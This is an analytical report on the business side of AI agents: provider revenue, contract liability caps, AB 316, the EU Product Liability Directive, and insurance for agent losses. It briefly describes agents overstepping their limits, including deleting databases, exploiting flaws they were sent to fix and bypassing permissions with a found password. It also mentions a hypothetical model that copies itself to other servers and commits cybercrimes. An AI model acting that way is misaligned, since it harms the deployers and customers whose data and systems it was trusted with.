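Anthropic is the developer most exposed to business caution. PitchBook (2026) puts businesses' share of its revenue at 80%, and InterCapital at about 85%. Sacra, using Anthropic's amended filing, reports that more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of revenue over the 12 months to September. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI depends less on businesses. InterCapital says most of its revenue comes from consumers, although Rike and Buchanan put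 businesses' share at more than half.

None of these figures separates regulated companies from the rest. Anthropic's largest customers may well be technology companies, like most of the heaviest spenders among Ramp's customers. If so, the businesses that contribute most to Anthropic's income are among the least hesitant about agents.

The share of revenue from agents is also unclear. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls the coding agent Claude Code the biggest driver of growth and says its annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in February. Anthropic's total was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion early in the second quarter, so Claude Code made up between 8% and 28% of it. Customers' own agents add to the agent share. Usage-based charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but they also cover chatbots and other software that isn't an agent.

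Limits on what agents may do needn't reduce this revenue much. An agent that reads a company's records and drafts a fix uses nearly as many tokens as one that also applies the fix. Anthropic loses more revenue when a customer refuses to use an agent, or when agents sit idle waiting for approval.

A rough calculation suggests that caution among regulated companies would have only a small effect at first. If they supplied 20% of Anthropic's revenue and had cut their spending by half (both figures are invented), revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $1.7 billion lower. Revenue actually grew by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, so the loss would equal about a month of growth.

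Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% that quarter, while news of the agent break-ins was spreading. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models comparing less well with its rivals', and also mentions customers' problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model. Those problems are a form of business caution and may have cost Anthropic some sales. But a customer who moves to OpenAI because of them still pays for frontier development.

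The longer term depends more on whether customers keep expanding their use. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and this spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With no revenue, that would cover computing costs for more than three years if spending stayed at its current level, or about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year.

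Anthropic has also committed to about $447 billion of purchases and leases before 2031, of which about $70 billion falls due in the first year. The rest averages $116 billion a year, well above Sacra's $80 billion estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. If large companies kept their agents at today's level for several years, Anthropic would need other customers or more money from investors to meet these commitments. Widespread and lasting caution could therefore slow development at Anthropic, probably from 2028. It would matter less to a rival such as Google, which can pay for AI research out of its other businesses.

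## Who bears the loss under contracts and liability law

A company that deploys an AI agent usually pays for the damage the agent causes, even when the fault lies in the model. The large AI providers write this into their standard terms, and liability law changes it less than one might expect.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm keeps a builder's accounts. The firm pays a software vendor $100,000 a year for an agent, which the vendor built on a large provider's model. The firm tells the agent to remove duplicate entries, but the agent deletes three years of the builder's records. Rebuilding them costs $400,000, and the builder loses another $1.6 million because it can no longer prove what its clients owe.

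Contracts cap the firm's liability to the builder at $500,000 and the vendor's liability to the firm at one year's fees. All these figures are invented. If each claim succeeds up to its limit and the provider pays nothing, the loss is divided as follows.

| | Loses or pays out | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | $2 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Bookkeeping firm (deployer) | $500,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
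| Software vendor | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Model provider | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The builder bears three-quarters of the loss, although it chose neither the model nor the agent's permissions. Limits like the vendor's are normal. Stanford's CodeX centre published figures in March 2025 from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, so a bank that spends millions on agents may be much better protected than the bookkeeping firm, but those contracts are rarely public.

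### Why the provider probably pays nothing

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers accept the service "as is", with no warranty that it is free of errors. Anthropic excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data, and caps its liability for other losses at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. A vendor with many customers of its own might have paid $5 million in that time, so the cap would be well above its $100,000 claim. The claim would probably fail anyway, because Anthropic has excluded lost data and never promised that its model wouldn't make such a mistake.

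The vendor would have had a slightly better chance under OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025. In that agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would largely work as their documentation described, and its excluded losses included lost profits but did not mention lost data. If the documentation said that the agent asks before deleting anything, and the agent didn't ask, the vendor might have recovered its $100,000. TermScout found a promise of this kind in only 17% of AI contracts. OpenAI replaced the agreement on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms.

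Providers also hold customers responsible for their agents. Google Cloud holds the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for deciding which data and systems it can reach, and for supervising it on live systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf and require them to set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions. Anthropic, in more general wording, makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account and requires it to decide where human review is appropriate.

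| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Whether it covers deleted records | No | No | No |
| General cap on liability | 12 months' payments (May 2025 agreement) | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Who supervises the agent | Customer | Customer | Customer |

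Google Cloud added its terms for agents in April 2025, more than a year before the break-ins of summer 2026, so fear of lawsuits after the break-ins is not the main reason for these clauses. ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's clause to September 30, 2026, after the break-ins, but the clause names Dots, OpenAI's autonomous agents, so OpenAI may have written it for that product rather than in response to the break-ins.

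### Indemnities for copyright, not for actions

The indemnities that providers advertise mostly cover copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to defend paying business customers against claims that the AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Microsoft made a similar promise in 2023 for its Copilot assistants, on condition that customers use the built-in filters. These promises are valuable because a copyright suit could cost a small company far more than it spends on AI, and Anthropic doesn't apply its 12-month cap to its own indemnity. But they don't help the bookkeeping firm, because the builder's complaint is about missing records.

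Even the copyright cover that AI providers offer is weaker for agents than for chatbots. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its service with technology it didn't supply, and OpenAI has a similar exclusion. An agent connects a model to databases, email and other software, often from several companies, so a provider would have more grounds to dispute a claim.

Google Cloud also states that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", which is what its output indemnity covers. A buyer could easily miss this, because Google Cloud's list of indemnified services includes Gemini Enterprise, a platform for creating and running agents. If an agent writes an advertisement that copies someone's text, the indemnity may apply to the advertisement's text, but it does not apply to actions such as deleting a folder or sending a payment.

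Some indemnities instead require the customer to protect the AI company. Under OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, a customer had to cover OpenAI's losses from outside claims related to applications the customer had developed. If the builder had sued OpenAI directly, the vendor, as OpenAI's customer, would have had to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, with no cap. Anthropic's requirement is narrower because customers must defend it only against claims about data they supplied or uses that it prohibits. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, Google expanded its customers' duty to indemnify it in October 2026 to include breaches of its rules involving AI agents.

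The builder would have difficulty suing the provider directly, even though the provider's liability cap wouldn't normally bind the builder, which never agreed to the provider's terms. Courts in the United States and England, among others, are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant.

OpenAI's copyright indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features, which gives the customer a reason to keep them on. A similar condition could make agents safer. For example, a provider could agree to pay for deleted records, up to a set amount, if the deployer had required approval for deletions. This would give the deployer a reason to keep the approval step and the provider a reason to make unauthorised deletions rare. The published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer nothing like this.

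### Less cover for new and cheap agents

The newest features often come with the least protection for customers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services (those still on trial) to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less, and exclude any indemnity. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities. A cautious company therefore has a legal reason to wait until a feature leaves beta, which would delay its use of new capabilities by the length of the trial.

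Caps based on fees are also unrelated to the damage an agent can do. A company with 100 employees that spends at the rate of the typical Ramp customer pays less than $20,000 a year for AI, so a 12-month cap would limit its combined claims against all its AI providers to less than $20,000. An agent may need only a single command to delete a database, which costs almost nothing in tokens.

The caps shrink as AI gets cheaper. A company might pay $130,000 for a year's work by an agent. If the price of the same work then falls 13-fold, as Roodman and Bye's estimate suggests it might in a year, the cap eventually falls to $10,000, but the records the agent could delete are worth as much as before. A buyer can avoid this only by negotiating a cap set at a fixed amount or a multiple of its fees.

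### Vendors that charge for results

Some software vendors accept a little more risk by charging only when their agents succeed. In 2023, Intercom introduced a price of 99 cents for each customer query its agent Fin resolves. Sierra, which also sells customer service agents, said in 2024 that it usually charges nothing for a conversation the agent doesn't resolve.

This gives the vendor a reason to improve its agent, and perhaps to pay for a better model, because it loses a sale every time the agent fails. But the vendor risks only its fee, which is 99 cents even if the agent deletes a customer's account while answering a question. The vendor may still collect that fee, because Intercom counts a query as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help.

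Payment by results could also encourage vendors to give agents more power. An agent that can issue refunds and change bookings will resolve more queries than one that can only explain the rules. If the extra permissions raise resolved queries by 10%, the vendor earns 10% more, while the deployer and its customers bear most of the loss from a serious mistake. A guarantee that covered harm as well as failure would offset this incentive, but the vendor would need to know what permissions each deployer had granted.

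### Blaming the AI is not a defence

A company can't escape responsibility to its customers by treating its AI as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

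Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved wrong information, not an action the chatbot took. The same reasoning would probably still apply to the bookkeeping firm, since it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software tells customers but not for what the software does to their records. The supplier of the chatbot's technology was not a party to the case, so the tribunal didn't decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from it.

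California has put a similar rule into legislation. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as showing that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or were less at fault than someone else.

AB 316 therefore rules out one defense but doesn't decide who pays. In a California court, neither the bookkeeping firm nor the provider could argue that the agent acted by itself. The firm could still argue that the model was defective, and the provider that the firm should never have given the agent permission to delete records. The law doesn't cancel liability caps in contracts between businesses, so the final losses in the example stay much the same.

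### Whose losses the EU directive covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further by holding makers of defective products liable even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products. Member states have until the same date in 2026 to write the directive into national law.

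The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. If the defendant doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume this if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the whole product, so a model provider could be liable for a defective model in someone else's agent. Companies can't use a contract to exclude or limit what they owe the injured person.

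However, the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage. Most losses from business agents fall outside it.

| Harm from a defective agent | Covered by the directive |
|---|---|
| It injures a worker by starting a machine | Yes |
| It destroys a private person's family photographs, which are costly to recover | Yes |
| It deletes the builder's accounts | No, because the builder is a company |
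| It deletes files that a self-employed person uses for both work and private life | No, because any professional use excludes data |
| It sends a private person's savings to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It leaks a private person's medical records | Not for the loss of privacy alone |

Other laws may cover some of these losses. For example, a person whose medical records leak can claim compensation under EU data protection law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

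Contracts will still mostly determine who pays for losses caused by agents that handle company records. The directive may still help business customers indirectly, because providers often sell the same model to consumers and companies. If a provider trains its model not to delete files without permission because it fears claims over lost family photographs, the builder's accounts become safer too. This effect is likely to be weaker for models trained or sold only for business use.

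### When liability creates demand for safer models

Suppose a better model would cut the yearly chance that the agent deletes the builder's records from 2% to 1%. With a $2 million loss, that is worth $20,000 a year in total. Under the contracts in the example, $15,000 of that goes to the builder, $4,000 to the bookkeeping firm and $1,000 to the vendor. If the better model costs an extra $10,000, the vendor won't buy it, because it can gain at most $5,000 from the $1,000 it saves and the $4,000 the firm would pay.

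The builder could in principle offer to pay its bookkeeper more to use a safer agent, much as deployers bargain with the provider in Tsoy's model, but the builder may not know that the bookkeeper uses an agent, let alone which model the agent runs on.

If the firm had to pay the full $2 million, it would have good reason to pay $10,000 for the better model, but it would look for cheaper protection first. A nightly backup that cut the loss to $50,000 would also cut the value of the better model to $500 a year. Removing the agent's permission to delete would protect these records even more cheaply. Liability would then make the builder safer and create demand for backups and permission controls, but almost none for a better-behaved model.

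Deployer liability therefore creates the most demand for safer models where limits and backups don't work well. A payment may be impossible to recover, and nobody can unsend an email containing confidential figures. If an agent is valuable because it makes payments or sends emails quickly, approval steps remove much of that value, and the deployer has to rely on the model's judgement. The deployer also needs a way to compare models' behaviour before it buys.

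Liability produces mostly paperwork when a company can avoid the loss by showing that it followed a procedure. The vendor of an AI agent might have a bookkeeping firm sign a statement that a person approves every deletion, then use that statement to avoid paying if something goes wrong. But in Anthropic's test of human reviewers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, so the approval step might stop very few mistakes. The same can happen when a large customer sends its vendors long security questionnaires but never tests whether their agents stay within their permissions.

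### Who should pay

The argument for making deployers pay is that they know more about the risks and have more control over them. The bookkeeping firm decides whether its agent can delete anything, knows what the records are worth and can keep copies. The provider knows little about this. The same model might be harmless in a company that gives it read-only access and dangerous in one that lets it manage the main database.

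If providers had to pay for every mistake, careful deployers would probably pay higher prices to cover careless ones. Providers might also forbid more uses they consider risky. Google Cloud already bars customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes, and more bans like this would slow the spread of agents even among companies that could use them safely.

The case for making providers bear losses is that only they can change most models. A deployer can't retrain a closed model that ignores instructions. Providers also see failures across many customers and have test results that a small firm couldn't produce. Under present contract terms, providers bear almost none of the loss directly, so their main reasons to fix faults are to keep customers or charge more.

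A reasonable way to divide losses would depend on what the deployer permitted the agent to do. If the bookkeeping firm allowed its agent to delete records and the agent deleted the wrong ones, the firm should usually pay. If the firm had withheld that permission and the agent used a password it found elsewhere to bypass the restriction, the provider should pay, because the firm had done what it could. This would reward deployers for setting limits and providers for training models that respect them. But the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the customer responsible in both cases.

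The hardest cases fall between these, such as when a firm tells its agent never to delete anything but gives it an account with permission to delete. The firm could have prevented the loss by removing that permission, and the provider by training the model to follow instructions more reliably, so there is a good argument for splitting the loss between them. Otherwise, one could neglect a cheap precaution and leave the other to bear the loss.

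Dividing losses in this way requires reliable records of what the agent could do, what its user told it and what it did. The deployer usually has the permission settings, while the vendor or provider may have the logs, and either could lose money by handing over its records. Companies could borrow a rule from the EU directive and agree in their contracts to presume that whoever withholds records is at fault.

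## Insurance for what agents do

A company that can't recover an agent's losses from its vendor or provider may be able to insure against them. Insurance could speed the spread of agents, because a company may accept a risk if an insurer covers it. It could also make agents safer, because insurers lose money when agents fail. But in 2026, many American insurers prepared to exclude AI from businesses' existing policies.

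### Why agents are hard to insure

Cyber insurance usually pays after a security event, such as an attack on a server or an employee's theft of data. An agent can do similar damage with access that the company gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production databases of PocketOS Software in April 2026. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) gives an example in which a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. Neither case involves a hacker, so the insurer may argue that no security event took place.

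Insurers also have little past data. A car insurer can set prices from millions of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of settled claims for AI agents. Any such record would go out of date quickly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of task that agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the oldest claims in a three-year record would come from agents that could only finish tasks about one five-hundredth as long as those today's agents can finish.

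The most serious problem is that one fault can cause losses for many clients at once. In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and more than $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the clients use the same model and a single fault causes all the losses, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Adding clients would increase the amount it has to pay in that one year.

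The second case is a realistic worry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that this dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem for insurers. Most of the other threats resemble risks insurers already know.

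### Exclusions from liability policies

General liability insurance covers a business against claims of injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defaming a competitor in an advertisement. Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could add them to policies from January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them.

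| Form | What it excludes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from the business's products or completed work |

The CG 40 47 exclusion defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. That would include almost any agent built on a language model. Even a builder who used AI for only one estimate might lose cover for a later claim on the whole project.

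*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use ISO's exclusion forms or their own versions. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

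The largest count of generative AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the company found 4,078 state records of these exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There were none a year earlier. But the records count filings rather than policies, and a single form could end up on thousands of policies or on none. An insurer that files one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia could account for 50 records, so all 4,078 could come from about 80 forms. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were using them.

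Insurers have reasons to avoid broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that a broad exclusion could make a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead. But Lam argues that exclusions help keep insurance available, because an insurer that can't exclude AI might refuse to insure a business at all. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said in October that the industry has to "put arms around" AI liability (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*), although Chubb is among the insurers that filed exclusions.

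These forms change coverage for agents less than the number of filings suggests. Standard general liability policies in the United States already exclude the loss of electronic data, so the bookkeeping firm whose agent deleted a builder's records would probably not have been covered even without these forms. CG 40 47 matters more if an agent orders the wrong part for a machine and the machine injures someone.

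The bookkeeping firm would normally rely on professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in its work. Berkley has a much broader AI exclusion for these policies and those that protect company directors. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) calls it an "absolute" exclusion because it applies to the use or development of AI in general. If exclusions like this became common, they would affect AI agents doing office work far more than the ISO forms do.

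### Cyber insurers clarify their policies

Cyber insurers have so far reacted more mildly. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Reuters found that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording. Most insurers were clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it still pays if an AI failure leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said that companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies and that it is developing new cover.

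Some executives told Reuters that insurers were discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. An insurer might classify the result as a business loss rather than a cyber incident. A company whose agent ordered ten times too much stock could then have no cover under either its cyber policy or its general liability policy.

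Policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it provide what insurers call "silent" cover. Most insurance for agents today is silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and insurers have not charged for the risk. A deployer may be getting free insurance, but won't know whether it is covered until it makes a claim. Silent cover also gives the deployer no reason to be careful, since the premium is the same whether its agent can delete the main database or only read it.

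### Whether missing cover slows deployment

An exclusion can make a company more cautious only if the company notices it. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, told Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that most companies have bought no AI insurance and have lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. She also warned that insurers don't always apply the exclusions they file.

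Exclusions are easy to miss. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that 38% of the more than 40,000 insurance forms in one analysis, all filed in less than four months, were exclusions. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that gaps left by the CG 40 47 exclusion may not be immediately obvious.

Contractors are a useful test because 97% of the records Trades Coverage found concern types of insurance that contractors commonly buy. In ServiceTitan's 2026 survey of more than 1,000 leaders in the trade, 38% reported a measurable effect of AI on their business, up from 17% in 2025. The exclusions may have slowed the growth of AI use, but there is no sign that they stopped it.

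*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a lack of insurance holds companies back. It cites surveys in which about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI over possible errors and malfunctions, and more than 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. But insurance doesn't prevent errors, so the 60% might have slowed down even with a policy. Respondents can also easily say they want insurance when the question doesn't mention a price.

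Exclusions could have more effect once customers ask about them. Gallagher notes that a gap in cover can put a construction company in breach of a contract or weaken its bid for one. A contractor that must show full liability cover to win a job may have to choose between using AI and getting the job. Companies will also hear about the exclusions when an insurer refuses a large claim.

Until then, exclusions probably do little to slow the spread of agents or make anyone safer. A company that doesn't know it is uninsured has no new reason to limit its agent. One that does know might be tempted to hide AI's part in an accident, or to keep fewer records of what its agent did, because the insurer could deny the claim over any connection with AI.

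### New policies for AI

A few insurers now sell policies that name AI risks. Leung and colleagues sorted some of them by the risk their public materials emphasise.

| Seller | Main emphasis |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Models that perform badly or get worse over time |
| Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market | False outputs and AI liability more broadly |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property and technology errors |
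| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks |

Leung and colleagues also include AXA XL, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines insurance with a safety standard for agents. They count a risk as covered if the seller names it on its product page, and warn that the contract may cover less. Their map therefore shows the most these policies might cover.

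An insurance policy's conditions for payment can matter more than the name of the risk it covers. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, before companies used agents based on language models. When Armilla launched its policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025, the Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy had fallen from 95% to 85%. A condition based on a drop in accuracy suits a customer service chatbot, because someone can measure its accuracy over thousands of answers. It suits the bookkeeping firm much less, because an agent that has always had a 2% yearly chance of deleting the accounts has not got worse when it deletes them.

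Kenneally says the specialised policies are usually narrow and their limits can be low compared with the risk. Contractors may also have to buy them outside the ordinary market. In August, Rosanes reported that no insurer licensed under a state's usual rules sold a policy that replaced the cover the exclusions remove. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO dealt with cyber risk in the same policies.

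According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But the paper recommends that insurers exclude losses they can't currently insure, such as those from a failure at a model provider. The bookkeeping firm could then insure against its own agent's mistakes, but not against a fault in the underlying model that hit thousands of firms on the same day.

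### When insurance makes accidents rarer

Insurance can make accidents more or less likely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to predict which by comparing three things: how distorted companies' incentives already are, how much less care companies take once insured (moral hazard), and how much the insurer does to prevent losses. Trout works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents, but AIUC did not fund the paper.

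As before, an accident would cost the bookkeeping firm $400,000, so a better model that cuts the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1% is worth $4,000 a year to it. If the firm buys a policy that pays everything above the first $50,000, the better model is worth only $500 a year to it, and the firm may stop looking for one.

The insurer can restore the incentive by charging less for the better model. That model lowers the insurer's expected payments by $3,500 a year, and if the insurer cuts the premium by the same amount, the firm again gains $4,000. But this only returns the incentive to what it was without insurance. For insurance to make the firm more careful than it was before, something else must have been making it too careless.

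Suppose the firm owns only $100,000. Bankruptcy limits its loss to that amount, so without insurance the better model is worth $1,000 to it. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof" because it can't pay what a court might order. An insurer that would have to pay the full claim has a reason to consider the whole loss, and can set the premium to reflect it. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance against losses it would never pay, so this benefit usually depends on a law or a customer requiring coverage. Trout cites research on oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve safety.

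According to Trout, companies may also be overconfident, expect the government to rescue them, or spend too little on safety research because competitors can copy the results. Insurers can respond by inspecting clients, refusing to cover careless ones, paying for research and lobbying for stricter rules. Whether they do enough to outweigh moral hazard depends on the market.

Trout expects insurance to help much less with accidents that harm a product's own customers than with catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers already reward sellers for safety, as deployers do in Tsoy's model, but outsiders can't. A company may also be overconfident about catastrophes because it has never experienced one, and the damage could far exceed what it owns.

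His examples of customer accidents include a coding agent that introduces a bug and shuts down a client's systems. For harm to outsiders, he imagines a model being tested that copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes, a more extreme version of the break-ins of summer 2026.

Insurers can still help with customer accidents by certifying products whose safety customers can't judge and by sharing the cost of research. Car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

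Trout favours a law requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialist company, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He doesn't expect the market to create this by itself. The insurance that cautious businesses are asking for mainly covers their own losses and their customers' claims, where he expects insurance to do the least for safety. His argument is largely theoretical, and he doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects.

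### What cyber insurance achieved

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are much less hopeful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers are unlikely to make AI much safer. Cyber insurers faced similar problems, including fast-changing threats, poor data and uncertainty about which precautions worked.

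One example of what went wrong is how lawyers handle information after a cyberattack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). They found that lawyers often take charge after a breach and limit what investigators write down, so that the other side can't use it in court. Some told investigators not to produce a final report. This may save the company money in a lawsuit, but the company and its insurer then have a harder time learning how to prevent the next attack.

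Agents create the same temptation, because the log of an agent's actions is the best evidence both of why it failed and against the company that deployed it. Trout agrees that insurers have sometimes helped clients avoid liability in this way. He suggests making companies pay for accidents whether or not they were careless, because they would then gain less by hiding a mistake.

Insurers were also slow to deal with silent cover for cyberattacks. The NotPetya attack of 2017 led to large claims under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. According to Leung and colleagues, Lloyd's then required clear wording on cyber risk, with a deadline of 2020 for some types of property business. When ransomware claims rose, cyber insurers raised prices and began to insist on precautions such as a second step at login. This made some clients safer, but only after insurers had lost a great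 deal of money.

A second login step wouldn't prevent an authorised agent from making a mistake. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber precautions wouldn't have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. Such precautions would have helped partly in the other 28. Her sample covers all kinds of AI, including chatbots that gave harmful answers, so the share could be different for agents. She classified the incidents herself, and her company would benefit if insurers looked for new kinds of evidence.

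Supporters of insurance point to better precedents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the dangers of electricity. But a tested electrical cable behaves the same way a year later, whereas a provider may replace an AI model within months. Insurers also don't seem to be examining AI risk closely yet. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. That gap is large, though the answers don't contradict each other, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

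For ordinary business policies, the history of cyber insurance seems a better guide than Trout's more hopeful cases. It is less relevant to his proposal for developers, because cyber insurance was mostly voluntary and spread over many companies, while he wants compulsory insurance for a few.

### Pricing an agent from its recorded behaviour

One way to make premiums reward safer agents is to base them on what each agent does. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with traces, which are logs of an agent's tool calls and messages. The insurer scores each action mainly by how hard it is to undo. On this measure, reading a file scores 0, sending an outside message 0.80, and a permanent deletion 1.00. The insurer then multiplies this score by a second one, which reflects how much the action could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens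 and how clearly a loss could be traced to it.

In the worked example, an agent fixes how a company's software reads dates, then updates the live database. It takes ten actions, eight of which are harmless reads, tests and checks. Editing the code scores 0.081. Updating the database scores 0.621 because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. A loss would cost the company $29,200.

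| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the whole job | 0.6 × 0.070 (the average action) + 0.4 × 0.621 (the worst) | 0.290 |
| Estimated chance of failure | 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6 × 0.290)) | 22.1% |
| Expected loss | 0.221 × $29,200 | $6,453 |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | Estimated separately | $18,327 |
| Premium | 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 | $12,324 |

For a single job, the premium is 42% of the amount at risk. Few companies would pay that, and they shouldn't have to. The agent's estimated chance of failure was only 5.9% before it updated the database, and in Xu and colleagues' scheme, the insurer could set a threshold that stops the agent at that point. Xu and colleagues estimate that a human review costs a typical software company about $80, so almost any reasonable company would pay for it.

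Their tests on 1,000 recorded coding jobs support this. More accurate prices did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss to the insurer. When high-risk actions also triggered a review, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%, and only 18.8% of jobs were reviewed. However, the researchers estimated these losses using their own rules rather than measuring real ones.

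The prices are still rough. The 22.1% comes from the formula's default settings, not from a count of how often such updates fail. Across 5,000 coding jobs, a failed job had a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pricing was far more accurate in a simulation, where the average error fell from $17,700 to $569. But the simulator generated both the agents' behaviour and the expected losses from the same hidden chance of failure, which makes the losses easier to predict than in real life.

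Even accurate premiums may be too low to keep an insurer in business. When the worst losses had a weight of 0.3, as in the example, premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of the simulated cases. A weight of 1 raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. That weight would also raise the premium in the example to about $25,150, or 86% of the amount at risk.

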